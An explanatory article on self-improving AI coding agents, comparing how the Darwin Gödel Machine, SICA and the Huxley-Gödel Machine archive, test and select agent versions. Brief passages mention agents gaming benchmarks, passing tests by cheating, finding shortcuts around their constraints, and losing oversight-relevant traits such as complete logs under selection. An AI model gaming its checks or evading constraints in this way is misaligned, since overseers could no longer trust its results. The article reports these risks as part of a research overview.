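# Selecting self-improving AI agents by how their descendants perform, and the risks

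## How self-improving agents are archived, tested and chosen

A self-improving AI agent is a program that rewrites parts of its own code to do its work better. The idea goes back at least to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they would ever need to make, because it could design its own successors. Working versions built on large language models are recent. Most are coding agents that fix bugs and write small programs, and they use the same skill to change their own code.

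Some self-improving agent systems keep their old versions in an archive and repeatedly pick one to rewrite itself. Earlier systems favour versions that score well on tests, while newer ones favour versions whose descendants have scored well.

### What an agent changes when it edits itself

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). Here θ is the foundation model, the trained AI model that does the reasoning and writes the code, and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. A foundation model on its own only turns input into output. The scaffold gives it files to read and commands to run, and determines what it sees at each step.

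In most archive systems, a self-modification changes the agent's code and instructions (Σ) but leaves the model (θ) frozen, so parent and child run on the same model. Ren and colleagues note that such edits are faster than retraining a model and easier to reverse. They can still matter a good deal. For example, one early agent's editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file, and a descendant gave itself a tool that shows chosen lines and replaces a single passage.

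### Once through the loop

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, divide self-improvement into three operations: proposing a change, getting feedback on it, and deciding what to keep. With an archive, the system must first choose which version will propose the change.

The archive begins with a single agent. A search procedure, which in most of these systems the agents cannot edit, chooses a parent from the archive. The parent receives a suggestion for improvement, usually based on the logs of tasks it failed, and edits a copy of its own scaffold to create a child. An evaluator runs the child on a set of programming tasks, and the share it solves is the child's own score. If the child still runs and can still edit code, the procedure stores it in the archive with its results. Otherwise the procedure discards it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025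 system, only about half of the children kept the basic ability to edit code. The procedure then chooses a parent again, and it may go back to a much older version.

A small made-up archive illustrates the vocabulary. The first agent, A, modifies itself twice, producing B and C. B has one child, D, and C has two, E and F. Each agent takes ten tests.

| Agent | Parent | Own score | Clade | Tests passed by the clade |
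|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2 of 10 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| B | A | 7 of 10 | B, D | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| C | A | 4 of 10 | C, E, F | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| D | B | 3 of 10 | D | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| E | C | 6 of 10 | E | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| F | C | 6 of 10 | F | 6 of 10 (60%) |

A lineage is a single line of descent, such as A to C to F. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, so C, E and F form one. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mammals, a clade that contains the smaller clade of primates. The last column of the table gives the descendant score, the share of tests passed by an agent and all its descendants together. A rule based on each agent's own score would pick B as the next parent. A rule based on the descendant score would rank B below C, E and F, because B's only child, D, did badly. The table doesn't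 show which rule is right, since D may have been an unlucky edit.

Besides tree-shaped archives, Zhou and colleagues describe chains, in which each version replaces the last, and graphs, in which a new version can draw on several lineages. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) fits the graph type because an agent compares its own attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage before editing itself.

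### Why the choice of parent matters

Testing is expensive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, put the cost of running one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, at about $350. A full run of their system, with 80 rounds of modification, took two weeks and cost about $22,000. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a cost of about $13,000 for a run on the same benchmark, mostly for testing. A system on that sort of budget can produce only a few dozen children, so each one produced from a dead-end agent leaves one fewer to produce from other agents. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, train a simple predictor to rank proposed edits before any are tested.

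The other difficulty is that a high-scoring agent may not produce better descendants. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding tests should also be better at improving itself, because editing one's own code is a coding task. Wang and colleagues dispute this, arguing that a high-scoring agent can have unproductive descendants while a weaker agent's descendants improve further. For example, an agent might raise its score by attempting every task three times and submitting the best answer, which would do little to help it edit its own code. Another might reorganise its tools, which would not raise its score immediately but would make later improvements easier. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that always choosing the top scorer did worse than spreading the choice across the archive, reaching 39.7% on SWE-bench against 50.0%, though this does not yet show that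 descendants' performance is the better guide.

### From track record to proof to testing

The idea of judging a change by what it leads to dates from the 1990s. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that changes its own policy (its rules for choosing actions) during one uninterrupted life. The paper's Success-Story Algorithm saves the old policy before each change. At intervals, it checks whether the learner has collected reward faster since the change than over the longer period before it. If not, it restores the old policy.

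Suppose the learner has lived 1,000 steps and collected 100 points. It changed its policy at step 600, when it had 40 points, and again at step 800, when it had 80. Since step 800 it has earned 20 points in 200 steps, a rate of 0.10. Since step 600 it has earned 60 points in 400 steps, a rate of 0.15. The change at step 800 has not sped anything up, so the algorithm undoes it. The change at step 600 beats the lifetime average of 0.10 and stays. In general, if the surviving changes began at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, the algorithm enforces

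R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Each change gets credit for everything that followed it, including reward that came only after later changes it had helped set up. This resembles scoring an agent by its descendants, but the learner has only one lifetime, so it cannot return to the same starting point and try another branch, as an archive allows. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes this approach as "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". Schmidhuber also co-authored the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the best-known system that chooses parents by their descendants.

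*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its starting program contains axioms about its hardware and code, its environment, and its utility function, the formal measure of success. A proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now yields more expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore claims that such a rewrite is globally optimal.

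A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, which for real software is nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an extra testing tool, which may help a coding agent or just confuse it, depending on the task and how the foundation model was trained. Nobody can derive the answer from axioms. Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces the proof with an experiment. It makes the change, runs the benchmark and checks the score.

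Testing changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they help made self-improving agents practical, but it weakened the guarantee. A proof covers everything in the utility function, whereas a benchmark covers only the tasks in it, and repeated runs of the same agent give different scores. A badly written utility function would also lead a Gödel machine to make bad changes. The archive partly protects against misleading benchmark scores, because the search can continue from other agents if a change that looked good turns out badly.

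### Terms from evolution and from oversight

Evolvability is the capacity to produce heritable variation that can be useful later. Recipes are an everyday example, since cooks copy and alter them. A plain bread recipe still works with a different flour or a handful of olives, and some of the variants are better than the original. Almost any change to a soufflé recipe ruins it. The soufflé may be the better dish now, but the bread recipe is more likely to lead to good new recipes.

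In lineage selection, whole lines of descent survive or disappear according to how they do over many generations. For example, a seed company might grow several lines of wheat for twenty years, then drop one entirely because its later generations kept failing, even if some of this year's plants from that line were excellent.

Proxy gaming means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, some will hang up on difficult customers. Proxy gaming can also happen without intent, because a search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep errors that happen to score well. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the hidden measure of accuracy did not change.

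An oversight-relevant trait is a property that helps people check or correct an agent, such as complete logs, readable code or refusal of unsafe requests. A coding test may give such traits no credit, but they can still spread or vanish through hitchhiking, biologists' term for the spread of a trait because it is inherited with another trait that selection favours.

### SWE-bench and Polyglot

Most scores in this field come from two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench gives an agent the code of a real open-source Python project and a report of a problem in it. The agent edits the project, often in several files, and the benchmark runs tests that the agent has not seen. Most groups use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have verified as solvable.

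Polyglot has 225 shorter exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. An agent usually writes the solution from scratch in one file. Typical tasks are scoring a bowling game or comparing poker hands. Paul Gauthier built the benchmark to evaluate Aider, his own coding agent. Zhang and colleagues consider Polyglot less likely than SWE-bench to be in foundation models' training data. It is also much cheaper to run, at about $5 for 60 tasks with the small model they used.

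To save money, researchers usually test on only part of each benchmark, which limits what they can conclude from a score. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine all come from two projects, 35 from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. With only 60 tasks, a gap of a few points between two agents may also be luck, since an agent that can solve half of all such tasks would score between about 37% and 63% on most random draws of 60. The tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports making them stricter for 251 of 500 coding tasks.

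### Where things stand in late 2026

Several groups now run loops of this kind. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a team at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) extends the loop from coding to writing papers and mathematical proofs. Reported scores on subsets of SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine to 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine. Because the three used different foundation models, it is unclear from these scores how much of the rise came from better searching.

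Sakana AI has also set up a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement, the hoped-for process in which each gain makes the next one easier. The company says it aims to do this with modest computing power. In its announcement, it acknowledged failures in its earlier systems, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

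It is still unclear whether any of these loops is recursive in the strong sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (September 2026), concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies have not established reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey separates gains on tasks from gains in the improver, the part of a system that proposes changes. To show that an improver has got better, researchers would have to give the old and new versions the same starting agent and budget, and compare what each produces.

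Chen and colleagues read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 22% checked the results of two or more complete reruns. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 4 made the comparison from identical starting points with the same budget. In the other 22, a better starting point or a larger budget could also explain a stronger final agent.

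## The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents by their own scores

Most later archive systems keep the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop and change one part of it. Zhang and colleagues released the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025 and presented the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The system picks parents mainly by their own scores, but it sometimes picks weaker agents too.

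### The formula for choosing a parent

The formula needs two numbers for each agent in the archive: its own score α, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents. The score factor, on the left, follows an S-shaped curve. It equals 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks and drops steeply below that. Zhang and colleagues call the factor on the right a novelty bonus. One working child cuts an agent's weight to a half, and two cut it to a third. The formula leaves out any agent with a perfect score, but every other agent keeps some chance.

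Take three invented agents:

| Agent | Own score | Working children | Score factor | Novelty bonus | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 24% |
| Q | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 65% |
| R | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 11% |

If none of the three agents had children, P would have a 61% chance of being chosen as a parent, Q 33% and R 6%. With four working children, P is much less likely to be chosen than Q, and with ten it would be less likely than even R.

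The novelty bonus depends on how many working children an agent has, but not on how good they are. P's weight would be 0.100 whether its four children all scored 60% or all scored 10%. Broken children don't count, so an agent that produces only broken children keeps its full bonus and can keep using up the budget.

### Making and testing a child

After the system chooses a parent, OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub. The parent then edits its own code to implement the proposal, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its foundation model.

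The o1 model also receives the benchmark's official tests for the failed task, so in principle it could pass on answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of solutions written to fit particular tests.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages to limit the cost. On SWE-bench, each child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. The strongest agents therefore have the most reliable scores, while an unlucky result on 60 tasks can leave a good agent with a low score and no further tests. The first 60 tasks come from two projects, Django and Sphinx, and the extra 140 add only one more, the astronomy library Astropy.

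The rule for entering the archive is much looser. Any child that runs and can still edit code gets in, even if it scores far below its parent. Zhang and colleagues require the ability to edit code because an agent without it cannot modify itself again.

This entry rule protects the ability to edit code by checking every child for it directly. Other traits have no such check, so a child whose code had become too tangled for a person to follow would still enter the archive as long as it could edit files.

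### Scores after 80 rounds

The Darwin Gödel Machine started from an agent with two basic tools. Over 80 rounds of modification, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. This roughly matched OpenHands, a good open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same foundation model.

Several of the edits that led to the best agent are simple. One makes the agent try again, up to three attempts in total, if it has changed no files or only edited tests. Later agents generate several solutions and use a foundation model to pick the best.

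On Polyglot, the search used 50 of the 225 tasks, and the best score on them rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on all 225 tasks, the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the difference more likely arose because the search favoured agents that happened to suit the 50 tasks than because those tasks were unusually easy. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat inflated for the same reason, since it also comes from tasks that the search used to rank agents.

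Even so, much of the improvement carried over to new settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its foundation model, the same agent solved 59.5% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model. Improvements transferred less well from Polyglot to SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%.

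All these scores come from models from 2024 and 2025. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a starting agent using a small open model solved 68.3% of the 60-task subset before any self-modification.

OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because newer models have memorised some of the solutions. All four tasks it gives as examples of this are among the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200. Memorisation is a bigger problem for the scores themselves than for the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because the first and last agents ran on the same foundation model and could both draw on anything it had memorised.

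### What happened without each part

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. One keeps the archive but has the original agent make every edit, so improvements to the agents never improve the editing. Another has no archive and always modifies the latest version that still works. The third, a greedy version, always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
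|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, the system made no progress on Polyglot, and one bad edit could hold back everything after it. When the original agent made every edit, scores rose early and then levelled off.

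The other gaps are less certain than they look. On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 tasks and the greedy version solved 15. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats of the reduced versions or of the SWE-bench run. The full system's SWE-bench run also cost more than twice as much as the run without self-improvement or the run without the archive, which cost about $10,000 each.

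### Weak agents with strong descendants

The SWE-bench run shows why the archive helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the system kept them and continued from them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, describes some of these weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs.

Such a drop may mean that the child really was worse at the tasks but carried a change that later edits could build on. Or the child may have been as good as its parent and had bad luck on the tests. In either case, its own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would perform.

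Node 24, another agent in the same run, was the starting point for a burst of successful new versions. The selection formula could not take their success into account when rating node 24, and each working child made node 24 less likely to be chosen again, however well that child did. The search still benefited indirectly, because node 24's high-scoring descendants were likely to become parents themselves.

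These cases come from one run, and Zhang and colleagues picked them out afterwards. In any large family tree, some agent will have more successful descendants than the others, partly by chance. The drops and node 24 therefore show that an ancestor's own score can mislead, but not how often.

### SICA always builds on the best agent so far

A search that built only on its top scorer would have abandoned the two weak ancestors. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes such a system, called SICA. It keeps an archive, and the agent looks through past results for ideas, but the best agent so far always makes the next edit. A child that does worse than its parent can therefore never become a parent.

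"Best" here includes speed and cost. For an agent with benchmark score p (between 0 and 1), average cost c in dollars per problem and average time t in seconds, the utility is

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300))

SICA stops an agent after 300 seconds on a problem and halves its utility for that problem. An agent that solves a problem for $2 in 120 seconds gets 0.5 for the solution, 0.20 for cost and 0.15 for time, a total utility of 0.85.

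The weights make speed so valuable that saving 48 seconds per problem counts as much as raising the benchmark score by 8 percentage points. An agent that gave up immediately at no cost would get 0.5, about the same as one that solved the problem for $10 in just under five minutes.

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds at a cost of about $7,000, mostly with the same Claude model as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%, but unevenly, with three consecutive agents scoring 44%, 27% and 53%. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster file editing, which mattered under the five-minute limit. In a separate run on difficult mathematics and science questions, SICA barely improved. The reasoning model it could call on was already good at these, and the added scaffolding may have hindered it.

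Robeyns and colleagues also found that early ideas shaped later ones. If an agent began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, later ideas tended to be variations on it. They suggest this makes results differ more from run to run. Building on a single best agent probably adds to the problem, because the search can't switch to another line of agents.

SICA reached 53% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 50.0%, but this difference does not show that SICA's rule for choosing parents is better, because the two systems began with different agents and used different tasks and time limits. For a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, designed to copy SICA's way of choosing parents. It did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

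### The assumption that better coders are better self-improvers

Both systems choose parents by how well they do at tasks, although a parent's role is to make a good edit to its own code. Zhang and colleagues call the link between these two abilities a key assumption, while Sakana AI presents it as a finding.

The assumption is most plausible for SWE-bench, because a self-modification in the Darwin Gödel Machine has the same form as a SWE-bench task. The issue is o1's request, and the codebase is the agent's own code.

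When the evolved agents did their own editing, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit, and the final score was 11 points higher. This suggests that the agents became better at self-modification over the run, which also offers some support for choosing parents by their scores. But that rule assumes that an agent scoring 45% is a better parent than one scoring 35%, and the comparison doesn't test that.

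One reason for doubt is that a good self-improver must also know what to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 decides this and stays the same throughout the run. The agent only implements the change o1 asks for, so a rising score isn't evidence that the system is getting better at finding useful changes.

The Polyglot run gives a more concrete reason. To save time, Zhang and colleagues had the agents take the Polyglot tests with OpenAI's o3-mini but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for self-modification. The best scaffold from this run more than doubled o3-mini's score on the full benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same scaffold scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent. The scaffold therefore helped the model that took the tests far more than the model that edited the agents' code, at least on these tasks.

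Wang and colleagues rejected the assumption and designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine around a different measure. Darzi and colleagues later tested how well a parent's own score predicts its next child's score. In each run, they made 96 edits to an agent's scaffold and measured the results. They then fitted two simple formulas for predicting a child's score. One used only the parent's score, and the other also used eight numbers summarising the text of the edit. Finally, they ran a search with each formula, using it to choose which proposed edits to try.

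Higher-scoring parents did tend to have higher-scoring children, which is unsurprising when a child inherits most of its parent's code. But as a guide for the search, the parent's score added little. These are the average scores over twelve runs on 145 Polyglot tasks that the searches had not used:

| Agent | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 57.4% | 22.0% |
| Best of the 96 initial edits, no further search | 60.6% | 24.2% |
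| Search guided by the parent's score | 60.4% | 23.0% |
| Search guided by the parent's score and the edit | 65.2% | 28.4% |

Searching by the parent's score did no better than keeping the best of the initial edits. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, adding information about the edit made a smaller difference of one to three points. The search that used only the parent's score was also greedier than the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it kept only four agents and favoured the best of them. Even the fuller formula predicted the children's scores weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.18 to 0.34 between predicted and measured scores, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship.

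## How the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine to score a parent agent by how good its descendants will become. They named it partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, whose 1957 account of clades inspired their measure. They first define the quantity an ideal search would use, which nobody can compute, and then a much simpler estimate that the working system uses instead.

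### The value of expanding an agent

Wang and colleagues treat self-improvement as growing a tree of agents. At each step, the search either has an agent create a child or tests an agent on one more task. When the budget runs out, the search returns one agent, and only that agent's success rate counts. A weak agent elsewhere in the tree therefore does no harm beyond the budget it used.

The definitions need some notation:

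- T is the current archive, and T_B is the archive when the budget runs out.
- π is the search policy, the full set of rules by which the search chooses its steps.
- U(a) is agent a's true success rate over all the tasks.
- Score_π is whatever the policy uses to pick the final agent.
- E[…] is the average over everything that could happen by chance.

Suppose the search expands agent a now and then follows its usual policy until the end. Global metaproductivity, or GMP, is the expected success rate of the agent it finally returns:

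GMP_π(T, a) = E[U(a*)], where a* is the agent in T_B with the highest Score_π.

This is a Q-value, which in reinforcement learning is the reward a learner can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and then follows a given policy. Here the state is the archive, the action is expanding agent a, and the only reward comes at the end.

GMP is the right quantity for the search as a whole, but it is a poor measure of any one agent. If a search on course to return an agent with a 70% success rate uses one modification on a hopeless agent from another part of the tree, the final result might drop to 69.9%. The hopeless agent's GMP is then 69.9%, even though it contributed nothing. Wang and colleagues consider GMP too broad to work with, and point out that the Gödel machine considers only the current agent and its descendants when deciding whether to accept a change.

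Clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, therefore counts only the agent's own clade:

CMP_π(T, a) = E[U(a*)], where a* is the agent in a's clade, within T_B, with the highest Score_π.

If the search could always identify the best agent, an agent's CMP would be the expected maximum of U over its clade. The hopeless agent's CMP might be 35%, because that is the best its clade is likely to reach.

An agent's clade includes the agent itself, so CMP reflects the agent's own performance as well as that of its descendants. An agent that solves 60% of tasks and has only worse descendants still has a CMP of about 60%, since the search could return the agent itself.

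### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 connects CMP to the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to the theorem, a search could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it had a CMP oracle, an imaginary device that gives the exact CMP of any agent. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Only the final agent's performance matters, and the search earns no reward along the way.
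2. Trials are repeatable. An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened earlier.
3. Proofs cost nothing.
4. Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The original Gödel machine has a harder problem because it runs only once, collects reward as it goes, and has to count the time it spends on proofs, during which its environment may change. The proof in Appendix A also assumes that the machine fully knows the utility function and its finite budget, so it never needs to test anything.

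Wang and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as a game with two agents, a parent and its child. The machine can accept the child, which becomes the new parent, or reject it and keep the old parent. The current parent then produces a new child, and the budget falls by one. When the budget reaches zero, the machine must return either the parent or the child.

If the machine accepts the child, it cannot go back to the parent, so the final agent must belong to the child's clade. If it rejects the child, it cannot go back to the child, so the final agent must belong to the parent's clade. CMP ignores every agent outside the chosen agent's clade, but the machine could never return any of those agents, so CMP equals the Q-value in this game.

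The Gödel machine accepts a child when it can prove that doing so gives a higher expected utility than keeping the parent. An oracle would supply both expected utilities directly. For example, if the child's CMP was 58% and the parent's was 52%, the machine would accept the child even if it solved 45% of tasks and the parent solved 50%. In a tie, it keeps the parent.

### The descendant score

Since no CMP oracle exists, the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the descendant score, which it calculates from the results it already has:

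descendant score of a = tests passed in a's clade / tests taken in a's clade

Later work uses the name CMP for this pass rate, including *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* and the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), a plain-language account of the same system. In these sources, an agent's CMP is a record of past tests, whereas the CMP in Theorem 1 is a forecast.

Take two invented agents, A and B, with two children each. Every agent has taken ten tests.

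| Agent | Own tests passed | Tests passed by its clade | Descendant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| Each of A's children | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| B's better child | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| B's other child | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |

A has the higher score of its own, but B is the better parent by descendant score because its edits have led to better agents, while A's have led to worse ones. B's better child has no children yet, so its only available score is its own 7 out of 10. The descendant score of any agent without children equals its own score.

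Pooling also makes the estimate steadier, since 30 tests give more evidence than 10. But the search uses only passes and failures, so an ancestor also gets credit when its descendants pass tests by cheating.

### How the search picks a parent

The search doesn't simply expand the agent with the highest descendant score. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and it expands the agent with the highest draw. The draws come from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve for most agents, whose shape depends on the clade's record:

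draw for a ~ Beta(1 + tests passed in the clade, 1 + tests failed in the clade)

B's clade has 17 passes and 13 failures, so B's draw comes from Beta(18, 14). Its average is 18/32, or 56%, and about two draws in three fall between 48% and 65%. B's better child has a higher average, 67%, but its curve is wider because it rests on only ten tests. About two draws in three fall between 54% and 80%. A wider curve gives agents with few tests an occasional high draw, and so a chance to be selected. The University of Cambridge says the method spends most of the budget on promising branches while still sometimes checking the others.

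If the six agents were the whole archive, the two systems would choose parents with roughly these chances:

| Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine, early in a run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 1% |
| Each of A's children | 5% | 1% |
| B | 4% | 14% |
| B's better child | 40% | 57% |
| B's other child | 33% | 26% |

Both systems would usually expand one of B's children, which have high scores of their own and no children yet. But the Darwin Gödel Machine is nearly three times as likely to return to A as to B, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine almost never returns to A.

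An agent whose clade has taken no tests has no descendant score, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Its draw comes from Beta(1, 1), which makes every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Darzi and colleagues point out that the average draw is then one half, regardless of what the agent's edit contains. That average can be too high or too low. In Wang and colleagues' Polyglot runs, the starting agent solved about 20% of the tasks, so an untested child looked far better than its tested relatives until results came in.

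### Sharper choices as the budget runs out

Late in a run, trying an unlikely parent makes less sense, since there is little time left for its line to improve. The search therefore multiplies both numbers in the Beta distribution by a factor τ:

draw for a ~ Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)), with τ = B/b

Here B is the total budget and b is what remains. The factor starts at 1 and rises to 2 when half the budget is left, 4 when a quarter is left and 10 when a tenth is left. In *Beyond the Node*, Lai, Lai and Liu (2026) use a similar factor in a system that writes rules of thumb for problems such as planning delivery routes. They explain that multiplying both numbers by the factor keeps the average draw the same but narrows the spread around it.

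With τ = 1, B's draw is higher than A's about 90% of the time. With τ = 4 and the same test results, it is higher more than 99% of the time. Raising τ to 4 has the same effect on the search as having four times as much evidence about each agent.

### Testing one task at a time

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both start testing a new child as soon as it is created, SICA on every task and the Darwin Gödel Machine in stages. Wang and colleagues object that a child can fail nine tasks in a row and still get more tests, while an older and more promising agent gets none. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides when to test agents separately from creating new ones, and assigns one task at a time, so it can stop testing a bad agent early.

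To decide which agent to test, the search runs another round of Thompson sampling using only each agent's own results. A's draw now comes from Beta(7, 5) and B's from Beta(5, 7), so when τ = 1, A's draw is higher about 80% of the time. The search is therefore more likely to test A, but more likely to expand B. This round excludes agents that have already taken every task.

After each test, the search updates the tested agent's own record and the clade records of that agent and all its ancestors. If B's better child passes another task, the child's own record becomes 8 of 11 and B's clade record becomes 18 of 31, while A's records don't change.

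### When to add an agent

At every step the search has to choose between testing existing agents and creating a new one. Wang and colleagues borrow a rule from UCB-Air, an algorithm for the infinite-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler can keep playing familiar slot machines or try a new one from an endless supply. The search creates a new agent whenever

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents in the archive,

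where N is the number of tests so far. With 10 agents in the archive, the search waits until it has run 47 tests before creating another. With 50 agents, it waits until it has run 679. Over the same stretch, the gap between one new agent and the next grows from about 8 tests to about 23. Wang and colleagues' main runs used 800 tests, which allows about 55 agents, since 800^0.6 is 55.2. An exponent of 0.5 would allow only 28 agents, each with more tests.

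With 55 agents and 800 tests, the rule gives each agent fewer than 15 tests on average. An agent that can solve half the tasks could easily pass from 4 to 11 out of 15, so its own score would be a poor guide to its ability, let alone its potential. With the same 800 tests, the Darwin Gödel Machine could give its usual 60 tests to only 13 children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can test each agent less because it pools results across clades.

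In their experiments, Wang and colleagues ran many of these steps in parallel. Each processor started a new step as soon as it finished the last one, using the latest results. This saved time but introduced bias, because several steps would start before the tree had grown, concentrating early tests on the first few agents to finish. To counter this, the first agent starts the search by creating five children in each parallel process.

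The other bias arises because agents usually finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones. The first results to arrive for an agent are therefore mostly passes, which makes new agents look better than they are. Wang and colleagues report that many agents succeeded on their first ten tasks before their success rates dropped quickly, and that the effect had almost vanished after 50 tests. In a run of 800 tests, however, at most 16 agents can take 50 tests each.

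### Choosing the final agent

The search chooses which agent to return using each agent's own record. It returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its pass rate, a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures), because a high pass rate from a few tests may be luck. Wang and colleagues call this the best-belief agent.

Suppose one agent has passed 9 of 10 tests and a second agent has passed 40 of 50. The first agent has the higher pass rate, 90% against 80%. But the 1st percentile of its distribution is about 53%, compared with about 64% for the second agent, so the search returns the second agent.

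Wang and colleagues' formula for this step appears to contain an error. It uses the regularised incomplete beta function, which gives the probability that a success rate lies below a chosen value. The agent that maximised this probability would be the least promising one in the archive. Calculating a percentile requires the inverse of the function, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* uses the inverse in its version of the rule, with the fifth percentile.

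### How far the theorem supports the search

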